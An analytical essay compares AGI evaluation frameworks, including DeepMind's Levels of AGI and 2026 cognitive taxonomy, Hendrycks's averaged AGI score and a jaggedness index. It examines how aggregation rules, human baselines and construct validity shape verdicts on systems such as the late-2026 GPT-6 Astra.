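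Scores can depend heavily on whether a test uses text or pictures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three psychological tests for ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both now about a year old. One test was Raven's matrices, which involves finding the pattern in a three-by-three grid and filling in the missing cell. People averaged 81% on the picture version, according to an earlier study, but 43% on a multiple-choice version written in symbols. The models tended to do better with text.

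The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions used different puzzles and only nine people tried the written one. But it suggests that a profile based on written puzzles could make the models look better at problem solving than they are, and that using pictures could do the same for people. Burnell and colleagues ask testers to vary the format of tasks, which would help reduce this bias.

The 2026 paper leaves LiDAR and direct image generation for later versions of the taxonomy, but it could have treated both as it treats text. Burnell and colleagues count a model's direct text output as generation, though they note that people produce text through hand movements. The same argument would let them include pictures, which people also make by hand. LiDAR measures distance, which people judge by eye, and depth perception is already on the list.

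As things stand, DALL-E 2, which Morris and colleagues rated as Expert, would get no credit in a 2026 profile for its main skill.

Some skills, such as communicating with animals, have no human equivalent. The Levels scheme counts them towards a superhuman system's generality, while the cognitive framework, at least in its first version, measures generality only within the range of human abilities.

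### Where the faculties overlap

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the faculties interact and overlap. They note that researchers often consider selective attention an executive function, and that a system's knowledge about itself could count as a kind of world knowledge, which falls under memory.

Working memory is the hardest case to classify. DeepMind defines it as the ability to manipulate information internally to serve a goal, for example by rotating an image in one's mind. The 2026 framework places it under executive functions because, despite its name, it involves coordinating memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. That makes it sound more like a composite faculty than part of a basic one.

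Roynard (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, uses this placement to support a different argument, that designers of AI agents mix up kinds of information that need different handling. For instance, one database gives stored facts a half-life of 69 days, though facts don't become less true with age. Roynard's reservation is that the taxonomy gives no rules for how long each kind of information should last.

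Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence that holding information in working memory is separate from manipulating it. In their second test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes and the player opens them one at a time. Once found, the token moves to a box that has not held it before, so a good player avoids boxes that can no longer contain it. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version. The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have.

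The second half of that conclusion is less secure. Adding text to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the text only made the same information easier to reason about, but GPT-5 may have had trouble reading the pictures. In that case the low score belongs under perception rather than executive functions. Because the models had the full record, the test also doesn't measure how well they hold information.

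One of zxsimon's games shows how hard it can be to assign a failure to one faculty. The player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes midway. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. Noticing the mistake is a success for metacognition. Failing to act on it could count against error correction, also part of metacognition, or against cognitive flexibility, an executive function. The taxonomy has no rule for which score to lower.

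*Benchmark Profiling* (2025), which has its own list of ten abilities, defends some overlap between them. It draws on a theory of human cognition that treats abilities as correlated but separable, and it argues that some overlap helps researchers see which mixture of skills a test rewards. That is a good argument when the aim is to understand a test, but overlap is more of a problem in a cognitive profile, where one underlying weakness might lower three of the ten scores and look like three weaknesses.

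### Other lists from the same science

Burnell and colleagues rightly call their list a starting point, because other researchers have drawn on the same human science and come up with different lists. Prunty and colleagues identified 18 capabilities in four families: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative abilities. The two groups had some contact, since Burnell and colleagues thank two of Prunty's coauthors, Lucy Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo, for feedback.

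Fang and colleagues list 14 domains, including emotion, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning and two for language, but none for learning. Burnell and colleagues cover some of these topics under other headings. For example, they include understanding other people's emotions in theory of mind, and cultural knowledge in memory. They count alignment with human values as a tendency and leave it out of the taxonomy. The two lists differ partly because their purposes differ. Fang and colleagues include culture and morality because people increasingly use language models in situations where these matter, even though cognitive science doesn't always treat them as separate domains.

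Fang and colleagues also find that the 2026 taxonomy has too little structure. It divides faculties into basic and composite, whereas Fang and colleagues arrange their domains in three layers, based on which abilities develop earlier in people and which support others. Perception, attention and memory are in the bottom layer, and metacognition and planning are in the top one. Burnell and colleagues class both metacognition and planning as basic, with planning under executive functions.

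Layers could help testers find the cause of a failure. If a system made poor moral judgments about people's actions, a tester could check whether it understood their intentions before blaming its moral reasoning. But Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't independently validated the links between their layers, and they don't claim that language models develop in the same order as people.

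A more basic doubt is whether human categories suit machines at all. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends starting from human theory because it is mature and well supported, but warns that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a language model than in a person. zxsimon finds it odd to say that language models have cognitive abilities, but grants that they behave in ways we would call cognitive in a person.

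Researchers have looked for separate abilities with factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two such studies. In the first, Burnell and others analysed results on 34 language-model tasks and found three factors, though these fitted the data less well than social scientists usually require. In the second, Ilić and Gignac expected to find several abilities familiar from human psychology, but found one factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge, and a general factor common to every test. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

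These results are weak evidence against the ten faculties. Psychologists find a general factor in people too, alongside more specific abilities. Factor analysis can also only find abilities that the tests measure. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they said the gap in testing was largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which are five of the ten faculties.

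## The overall verdict when abilities are uneven

People who ask whether a system is an AGI usually want one answer, but AI systems are far better at some things than at others. To turn many scores into one verdict, someone has to decide how much a weakness counts, and that decision can affect the verdict more than the scores do.

### Most tasks, all faculties or an average

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most of them, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some. A few exceptional strengths or weaknesses don't change the rating. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall.

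Morris and colleagues use "most" to mean a share of tasks much higher than half, though they hesitate to set a rule such as "at least 90%". But they also write that a tester can show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Taken strictly, that would let a handful of failures disqualify a system that had passed 95% of the benchmark. They argue that in practice, once a system passes the large majority of tasks, including new ones that testers have added, its remaining failures will probably be too specialized or unusual to matter.

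Burnell and colleagues don't calculate an overall rating. They discuss three patterns that a cognitive profile might show: below the human median in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten. A system's lowest score determines which pattern it fits, whereas Levels of AGI rated systems by their performance on most tasks. Burnell and colleagues write that lagging behind people in even one faculty "would clearly demonstrate the system cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

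Doing well in all ten faculties is still far from doing well at all tasks, because testers have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty, which can hide a weakness. For example, the taxonomy lists six kinds of learning. If a system is at the 99th percentile in five of them and at the 10th in learning by watching others, averaging the percentiles gives it 84 for learning, and the profile doesn't show the weakness. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, which estimates ability from someone's answers to questions of varying difficulty, might give more robust scores than simple aggregation. But it could hide the same weakness if testers used it to produce one number per faculty.

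*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, averages scores across ten cognitive components, each weighted 10%. The components are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities, and overlap with DeepMind's ten faculties but aren't identical to them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The largest shortfall was in long-term memory storage.

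Hendrycks and his co-authors measure progress toward AGI with an average, which lets strengths partly make up for weaknesses. No component can add more than ten percentage points, so superhuman mathematics can't compensate for a missing memory. And since they put AGI at 100%, a system has to earn full marks in every component to qualify.

This example uses a hypothetical system that beats 99% of people in nine of DeepMind's faculties but only 20% in learning. For simplicity, it assumes that both DeepMind schemes use the same comparison group and that one in ten benchmark tasks tests learning. For the Hendrycks score, it assumes full marks in nine components and two points out of ten in long-term memory storage, the closest match to learning.

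| Rule | Result for the invented system |
|---|---|
| Levels scheme, if a system must pass 90% of tasks | Virtuoso AGI |
| Levels scheme, if a system must pass 95% of tasks | Emerging AGI |
| Cognitive framework | Below the median in one faculty: "significant cognitive weaknesses" |
| Hendrycks average | 92%, so not yet AGI |

Raising the pass mark from 90% to 95% lowers the system's rating by three levels, so the verdict depends heavily on a figure that Morris and colleagues declined to set. Under the grid, a general system should also be able to learn new skills, so a strict reader might not call this one general at all. It would then count as narrow AI, an odd label for a system with such broad abilities.

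The lowest-score rule puts the system in the same category as one that is below the median at everything, and readers can't see the difference unless they look at the chart. The average errs in the other direction, because a score of 92% makes the work seem nearly finished even if the missing ability is the hardest to build. A system with 9.2 points in every component would get the same score.

The choice of rule can even change which of two systems ranks higher. A steady system at the 60th percentile in everything ranks above the invented system by lowest score (60 to 20) but below it by average percentile (60 to 91). Under the Levels scheme, the steady system is Competent, which places it below the invented system if the pass mark is 90% and above it if the pass mark is 95%.

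Which result is most useful depends on the job. The system's poor learning may not matter to someone who wants answers to self-contained legal questions, but it will matter a great deal to an employer who wants the system to take on a new role and improve over a year.

### How rare it is to be above the median in everything

Few people would be above the median in all ten faculties, though that may sound only slightly better than average. Half of people are above the median in any one faculty, so if scores in the ten faculties were independent, (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would be above the median in all of them.

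That is too pessimistic, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A more realistic assumption is that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores are also jointly normal, meaning they follow bell curves both singly and in combination, the answer is 1 in 11.

We can treat each score, measured from the median, as the sum of a general part G, which is the same in all ten faculties, and a specific part S, which differs for each one. If all these parts are independent and have the same variance, every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median in a faculty when G + S is above zero, which means S is greater than −G. To be above the median in all ten, a person needs −G to be smaller than all ten values of S. Since −G follows the same bell curve as each S, these are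 eleven independent numbers from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance of being above the median in all ten is therefore 1/11.

With n faculties, the answer is 1 in n + 1, so an "all" rule gets stricter as the list gets longer. The answer would be 1 in 15 with the 14 domains that Fang and colleagues use, and 1 in 19 with the 18 capabilities that Prunty and colleagues use. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on how finely researchers divide up the mind, which is partly a matter of convenience.

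Under the same assumptions, 10 people in 11 are below the median in at least one ability. Their profiles fit the pattern that Burnell and colleagues describe as showing "significant cognitive weaknesses", which seems harsh for people who mostly hold down jobs and run their lives. The comparison is still reasonable for testing whether a machine has the whole range of human abilities, but it is less suitable for testing whether a machine is as general as a typical person.

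The calculation also qualifies their remark that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches "the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". That is true for one faculty at a time. But by symmetry, only 1 person in 11 is below the median in all ten, so if a system were barely above the median in every faculty, the other 10 people would each outscore it in at least one.

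Reaching the 99th percentile in all ten faculties is far more demanding. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, about 1 person in 100,000 would do it, and a sample of a few thousand would probably include nobody who did. Still, around 7% of people would outscore, in at least one faculty, a system exactly at the 99th percentile in all of them. The 2026 paper's text and figure therefore differ in substance as well as wording. The text puts the system at the 99th percentile, where ten people in a sample of 1,000 would outscore it in each faculty, while the figure's caption puts it above the sample maximum, where nobody in the sample would outscore it in any faculty.

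Measurement error also makes an "all" rule harder to pass. Suppose a system's true standing in every faculty is above the median by one standard error, the typical size of the error in a score. It has an 84% chance of scoring above the median in any one faculty. If the errors are independent, it has only an 18% chance of doing so in all ten, so testers would usually report a weakness that wasn't there. This is a good reason to show the uncertainty around each score, as Burnell and colleagues advise.

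### No label and no conversion

Burnell and colleagues don't call any of the three patterns AGI. They also don't say how the patterns correspond to the 2023 levels, so any mapping between them is an interpretation. They say the taxonomy covers the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI "should be able to match". This suggests that a system with a serious weakness in one faculty wouldn't qualify, but they don't say what would be enough to qualify.

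A system can meet a standard in one scheme without meeting the standard with the same percentile in the other. Because the two schemes use different comparison groups, a system at the 55th percentile in all ten faculties is above the median in each but could fall well short of Competent AGI. The invented system above is Virtuoso AGI if the pass mark is 90%, but it is below the median in learning and so does not reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

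### Measuring the unevenness itself

Two months before the cognitive framework, some of the same researchers, including Morris and Burnell, proposed measuring unevenness directly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls a system "jagged" when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern.

They begin with a set of tasks and a group of people who have done them. For each task, they subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The resulting z-score is how many standard deviations the system is above or below the group's average. They cap it at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one extremely superhuman result doesn't outweigh the rest. The z-scores form a jaggedness profile, and their standard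 deviation is the jaggedness index. An index of 0 means that the system has the same z-score on every task.

As an example, they compare two Gemini models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. People average 6.24 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z-score | Jaggedness index |
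|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the task where the older model was weak. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between a model's two scores, and those scores depend on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from an expert group. Against ordinary adults, both models might reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indices about 2.0 and 1.3. The authors use the example to illustrate the method and don't endorse these two benchmarks.

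The index also doesn't measure how good a system is or show which way it is uneven. The invented system, with nine faculties at the 99th percentile and one at the 20th, would have an index of about 0.95, but so would a system with one faculty at the 99th percentile and nine at the 20th. The index therefore works best alongside a measure of level, which is its proposed use.

In the jaggedness report, Morris and colleagues use the 2023 scale for a system's AGI level, but they now describe that level as the "floor" of its general capability, with spikes of higher ability above it. They also write of "lagging valleys of lower performance", so some abilities can apparently lie below the floor. That is closer to the 2023 scale's "most tasks" than to the cognitive framework's lowest-score rule, which the everyday meaning of "floor" would suggest. They give a formula for jaggedness but none for the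 floor, so the choice between "most" and "all" remains unsettled.

The report also discusses which abilities a profile should cover. One option is cognitive abilities, as in the framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March. These fall into a manageable number of categories, about ten to twenty. But the report warns that such a list might lead people to overlook skills that humans don't have, and that without further research, policymakers and users may not know what a peak in memory or attention means in practice. Another option is practical skills such as writing and coding, which are easier to interpret, but there are thousands of them. A third is to follow what people use AI for, though that will change as the economy does.

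They track spikes as well as the floor because two systems at the same level could have very different effects. A system with a Competent floor and the right spikes might replace workers in some industries long before anyone builds an Expert AGI. They also hypothesize that highly jagged systems will tend to complement workers, who can fill the gaps, while smoother ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people and then replace them quickly. They offer no data for this. If they are right, even a carefully calculated single verdict will be a poor guide to when AI will affect jobs.

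### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, wrote that it remained to be seen how well Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "for me personally, I do think we're there". Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived".

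In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September, the AGI Society (2026) pointed out that neither of them had said which definition they were using. The society, which has a conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game onwards. It found evidence on several dimensions but no evidence from direct tests of Astra on others, and it noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

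It also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then formalized and verified it. The solution therefore belongs in the internal model's profile, not Astra's.

One test on the society's list has a fixed pass mark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. This puts a number on "most", which Morris and colleagues had avoided doing. But a clear pass mark still leaves open which tasks to include. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence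 than AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and probably a genuine advance. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. If he is right, Astra's abilities are uneven in a way that benchmark scores would tend to hide, since benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers.

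Astra would be at least Emerging on the 2023 scale, since ChatGPT had already reached that level in 2023, and there is a reasonable case for Competent. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and mathematics was one of the areas that had held ChatGPT back. Morris and colleagues had no standardized benchmark when they classified ChatGPT, and they called their placements approximate, so someone judging just as approximately today could defend calling Astra a Competent AGI.

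These results aren't enough to establish that rating, however, because it requires Astra to match the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of tasks, and most of the published scores aren't percentiles. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and its 41.4% on AutomationBench are shares of the available marks. Without scores from skilled people on the same tasks, we can't tell whether 41.4% is excellent or poor. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, since it corresponds to Virtuoso AGI.

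The cognitive framework permits even less, because showing that Astra is above the median in all ten faculties would require human baselines in all ten, though one clear weakness would be enough to show that it isn't. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one of the few results with a human comparison. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That is good evidence of learning and problem solving within a single kind of task, but it doesn't give a percentile for either faculty. Long-term learning would be a sensible place to look for a weakness, because Burnell and colleagues want systems to retain what they learn over time and note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single context. The Hendrycks score of 57% is for GPT-5, so it can't be used as Astra's.

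Shane Legg, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, has his own threshold, "minimal AGI". In a December 2025 podcast, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he said that an AI reaches it once it can do at least the cognitive tasks that people normally can. He had defined "AGI" in almost the same way in an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Legg likes this threshold because a system below it would fail at things we expect of people, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one. "Full AGI" comes later, when AI can match the whole range of human cognition, including the work of exceptional scientists and composers.

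Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The system first tries a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which testers know how people typically perform. A system that fails any of them isn't a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team of people spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may examine the system's inner workings. If they find no such task, Legg would say that for most practical purposes the system is a minimal AGI.

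Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition at Competent AGI. His test is stricter than their "most tasks" standard because it allows no failures, but more lenient because the system only has to do what people can typically do, which for many tasks is less than a skilled adult can. Passing every task is hard even when each one is easy. If 99% of people can do each of 1,000 tasks, people will still fail ten of them on average. Legg's second stage makes the test harder because the team is free to search for the tasks the system does worst.

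At the time of the interview, Legg thought AI systems fell short. They were poor at continual learning, the kind a new employee does over months in a job, and at some visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars is larger when one is further away. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing either weakness. He was talking about the systems of 2025, so his remarks don't show that Astra has the same weaknesses.

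Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and estimated that full AGI would follow three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In the Google DeepMind podcast, he said minimal AGI might take one year or five, and guessed about two. Astra came out less than nine months after the podcast, so if it is a minimal AGI, it arrived sooner than his shortest estimate of one year.

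## Capabilities or mechanisms: whether the newer framework keeps the rule

The first principle in "Levels of AGI" is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes. Burnell and colleagues say they follow the same rule, but they took their framework's ten faculties from research on how the human mind works. The framework has changed the rule if a system needs a human-like mind to score well on those faculties.

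### The rule in 2023

Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. They focus on the second question because capabilities are easier to measure and matter more for judging a system's effects. They object to Gubrud's comparison with the brain, pointing out that transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, have succeeded without learning as people do.

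Under this rule, a system can count as an AGI without thinking like a human, being conscious, or being sentient (able to have feelings). This doesn't mean that machines lack these qualities. Two researchers can agree that a system is a Competent AGI and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

The rule in "Levels of AGI" depends partly on what researchers can measure today. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues say that research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, may eventually let testers measure processes too, and that such measures may be relevant to future definitions of AGI.

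### Marr's three levels

When Burnell and colleagues restate the rule, they cite David Marr, who studied vision and argued in a 1982 book, *Vision*, that researchers can describe any information-processing system at three levels. One of Marr's examples is a cash register:

- The computational level is what the register computes and why. It adds prices, because the customer owes their sum.
- The algorithmic level is the procedure, including how the register represents numbers. It might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the tens, or it might work in binary.
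- The implementation level is the physical medium, such as metal wheels or transistors.

A child adding with a pencil may follow the same procedure as an old mechanical cash register, though the medium is very different. An electronic register working in binary gets the same total by a different procedure. The capabilities rule applies only at the computational level, where only the total matters.

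"How a system does it" can mean either the procedure or the medium, and Marr's scheme separates the two. The 2026 paper is neutral about the medium throughout but less consistently neutral about the procedure.

The newer framework follows the rule closely on memory. Most research on human memory concerns particular brain mechanisms, such as short-term and long-term memory, and Burnell and colleagues say these may not be relevant to AI. They therefore want testers to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. A system could store a fact in its network, keep it in a built-in database or reread its own notes.

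### Do the faculties bring mechanisms back?

One could argue that the newer framework breaks the rule of judging capabilities rather than mechanisms, because its faculties come from theories of the human mind and some of their definitions refer to inner processes. If both are true, a system might need to work like a person to get full credit.

Burnell and colleagues do draw on brain imaging and studies of patients, as well as on behaviour, for their list. They distinguish low-level perception, such as detecting edges, from high-level perception, such as understanding a scene, because there is evidence that the two are separable in people. But the origin of the list doesn't determine how testers use it. Someone could list the jobs in a kitchen by watching human cooks and still judge a machine by tasting the food.

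The premise about definitions is correct for some entries in the taxonomy.

| Entry | What the definition says about inner processes | What testers can observe from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Applying logical principles or drawing inferences; automatic pattern matching typically doesn't count | Whether conclusions are valid, including on altered problems |
| Working memory | Manipulating information internally | Success at tasks that need intermediate steps |
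| Planning | Broadly, building and pruning a tree of possible decisions | Whether the planned actions reach the goal |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes | Whether stated confidence matches results |
| Forgetting | Removing outdated or irrelevant information from memory | Whether outdated facts still affect answers |
| Thought generation | Producing internal thoughts | Little, unless the system shows its thoughts |

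Read literally, the definition of forgetting requires a system to remove information, so it favours one procedure. A system with ample storage could instead keep every address a customer has ever had and always use the newest. It would get the main benefit of forgetting but fail to meet the definition, because it would remove nothing.

Even so, the conclusion follows only if testers withhold credit because of how a system reached its answer. The protocol includes no such instruction, and a percentile depends only on scores. The objection therefore applies to the wording of several definitions but not to the scoring.

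There is one partial exception. Burnell and colleagues imagine testing a system's memory for historical events. If the system looks up the answers on the internet, they write, the test measures only its ability to search, not its memory. The source of the answers therefore affects what the score means, even though the answers might be identical. They call such cases thorny and leave them to be settled test by test.

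### A system that is right for unknown reasons

Suppose a system solves 98 of 100 logic puzzles and nobody knows how. Under the 2023 rule, it has shown that it can solve such puzzles. The 2026 paper is harder to apply because it says that, typically, "automatic pattern matching would not be considered reasoning". A tester who took that literally would have to look inside the system before crediting it with reasoning.

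The tester could instead use the idea of pattern matching to predict behaviour. A system that has only learned what correct answers usually look like should do worse when the puzzles use invented words, include an irrelevant premise or have a valid conclusion that sounds absurd. This kind of weakness is common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted language models' scores.

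Suppose a system scores 98 on a set of reasoning puzzles, and a tester then alters the puzzles. If the score drops to 60, the system's ability is narrower than it first seemed, and the tester can say so without knowing the mechanism. If the score stays at 98 however the tester alters the puzzles, calling the system a pattern matcher no longer predicts any failure, and it would get full credit for reasoning under the capabilities rule.

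That is probably also the best reading of the 2026 paper. Its sentence about pattern matching includes the word "typically", but it calls its focus on what systems accomplish an important characteristic of the taxonomy. The human baseline also supports this reading. Testers won't check whether each person worked through a puzzle logically or recognised a familiar type, so if they checked only the machine, the percentile would compare two different things.

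Thought generation is harder to reconcile with the rule. Burnell and colleagues admit that thoughts are internal by definition and may be "difficult or impossible to evaluate". They include thought generation because conscious thought is critical to human problem solving and because there is substantial evidence that thinking helps AI systems. Their remark about conscious thought is about people, and the paper doesn't require an AGI to be conscious.

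If thinking helps a system, the benefit will already show in its scores for reasoning and problem solving. Separate marks for thoughts would count that benefit twice. Thinking also doesn't always help. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched off the explicit reasoning of four models, their scores on written multiple-choice pattern puzzles rose, though results on two other versions of the puzzles were mixed. A system that answers better without visible thoughts shouldn't lose marks for not having them. The approach most consistent with the rule is to study a system's thoughts to explain its results, but leave them out of the score.

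Metacognition raises a different problem, which is what counts as the system's behaviour. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 tasks from human psychology for 54 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. In one task, the models answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave a confidence level for each answer. A correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one 71% of the time for people and 57% of the time for the models, where chance would give 50%.

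The models did much better on another measure. Before a language model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. When Hou and colleagues used these probabilities instead of the stated confidence, the figure rose to about 71% across the 48 models for which they could calculate it. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' accuracy that was missing from the stated confidence. A developer with access to the probabilities can use that information, but a user who reads only the statements can't, so the phrase "what the system can do" doesn't settle which number belongs in the profile.

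### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. In 2023, Morris and colleagues suggested that an AGI benchmark might include tests based on theories of human intelligence. They warned that researchers must first check whether these tests are suitable, since many may lack construct and ecological validity when given to machines.

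Burnell and colleagues list construct validity as one of three sources of uncertainty in a profile. They worry that a set of tasks may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, or that a system may have seen the questions before. This concern is narrower than the 2023 warning, because a task that isolates working memory in people could still measure something else in a language model.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. They argue that psychologists calibrate a test for a particular population, so researchers commit an "ontological error" if they read a machine's score as a measurement of the same human trait without validating the test again for machines.

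They illustrate the risk with personality questionnaires. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every statement, including both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer to 2, so the average is 3, close to the human average on many traits. The model therefore looks like a typical person, even though it gave the same answer to every statement.

They want researchers to check for measurement invariance. If X is a test score, ξ the true level of the ability and g the group being tested, the distribution of scores should satisfy F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ). This means that people and machines with the same true ability should have the same distribution of scores.

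The results in *CogBattery* suggest that several familiar tests don't have this property.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 33% correct | 75% correct |
| Repeat three digits backwards | 96% correct | 61% correct |
| Name a colour when the accompanying word names a different one | 93% correct | 56% correct |
| Say whether a letter matches the one two places back | 7% false alarms | 33% false alarms |

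Repeating nine digits in order is far harder for people than repeating three backwards, but it is easier for the models. No single level of "digit memory" would predict both of the models' scores, at least if the test worked the same way for them as for people. The likely reason is that the digits stay visible to the models, so repeating them is closer to copying than to remembering. The false-alarm figure for the last task covers ordinary letters but not deliberately misleading ones.

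These differences partly reflect the tests, since Hou and colleagues compared the models with earlier human results and didn't give people the text versions. Burnell and colleagues would avoid this problem by giving models and people the same tasks under the same conditions. Some gaps also shrink in larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the extra difficulty with conflicting colour words was no longer reliably greater than in people, but the excess of false alarms remained.

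A cognitive profile is meant to indicate how a system will cope with tasks beyond those tested, which requires the tests in each faculty to have something in common in machines as well as in people. Mechanisms therefore matter for prediction, even though the capabilities rule keeps them out of the definition of AGI. A supporter of the rule might reply that a system that outperforms 80% of people on a set of memory tasks has done so, whatever the tasks measure. Sühr and colleagues themselves grant that such comparisons can offer valuable insights into what models can do. But if the tests have nothing in common in machines, the profile is only a record of past results.

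### Whether human groupings hold in language models

Researchers can look for such common abilities in test results. If two mathematics tests both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the two tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, which they call discriminant validity. If every test correlates equally with every other, there is little reason to treat mathematical ability as separate from general ability.

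Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, three years before Burnell led the cognitive framework. They used results from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, for 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. They kept 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, dropping those with missing data, no clear cognitive basis or a near-duplicate. Burnell labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require. The team then used factor analysis to group the tasks by the models' scores, and compared the groups with the labels.

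The researchers interpreted their three factors as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variation in scores, and the researchers concluded that the models' capabilities were "not monolithic". The statistical fit was poor, at 0.70 on a common measure where the usual minimum is 0.90, but they had expected this with so few models. A second, Bayesian method, better suited to small samples, gave much the same three groups.

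The factors only partly matched human categories. Language modelling, the ability to predict the next piece of text, has no separate entry in the 2026 taxonomy. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be worse at language modelling and better at reasoning. The 2026 taxonomy puts deduction under reasoning, but the two tasks Burnell labelled as deductive reasoning were only weakly related to the reasoning factor, and the Bayesian analysis grouped them with comprehension.

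All these models are now several years old, and the study is most interesting for its method. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues inferred abilities from the models' scores. The 2026 framework starts from abilities known in people, and testers will have to find out whether those abilities fit models' scores.

Later studies used many more models. The general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found explained 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, repeated the 2023 method on 4,395 models and 19 tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and Kearns argued that it was mostly a stand-in for model size. People have no equivalent of model size that affects nearly all their test scores so strongly.

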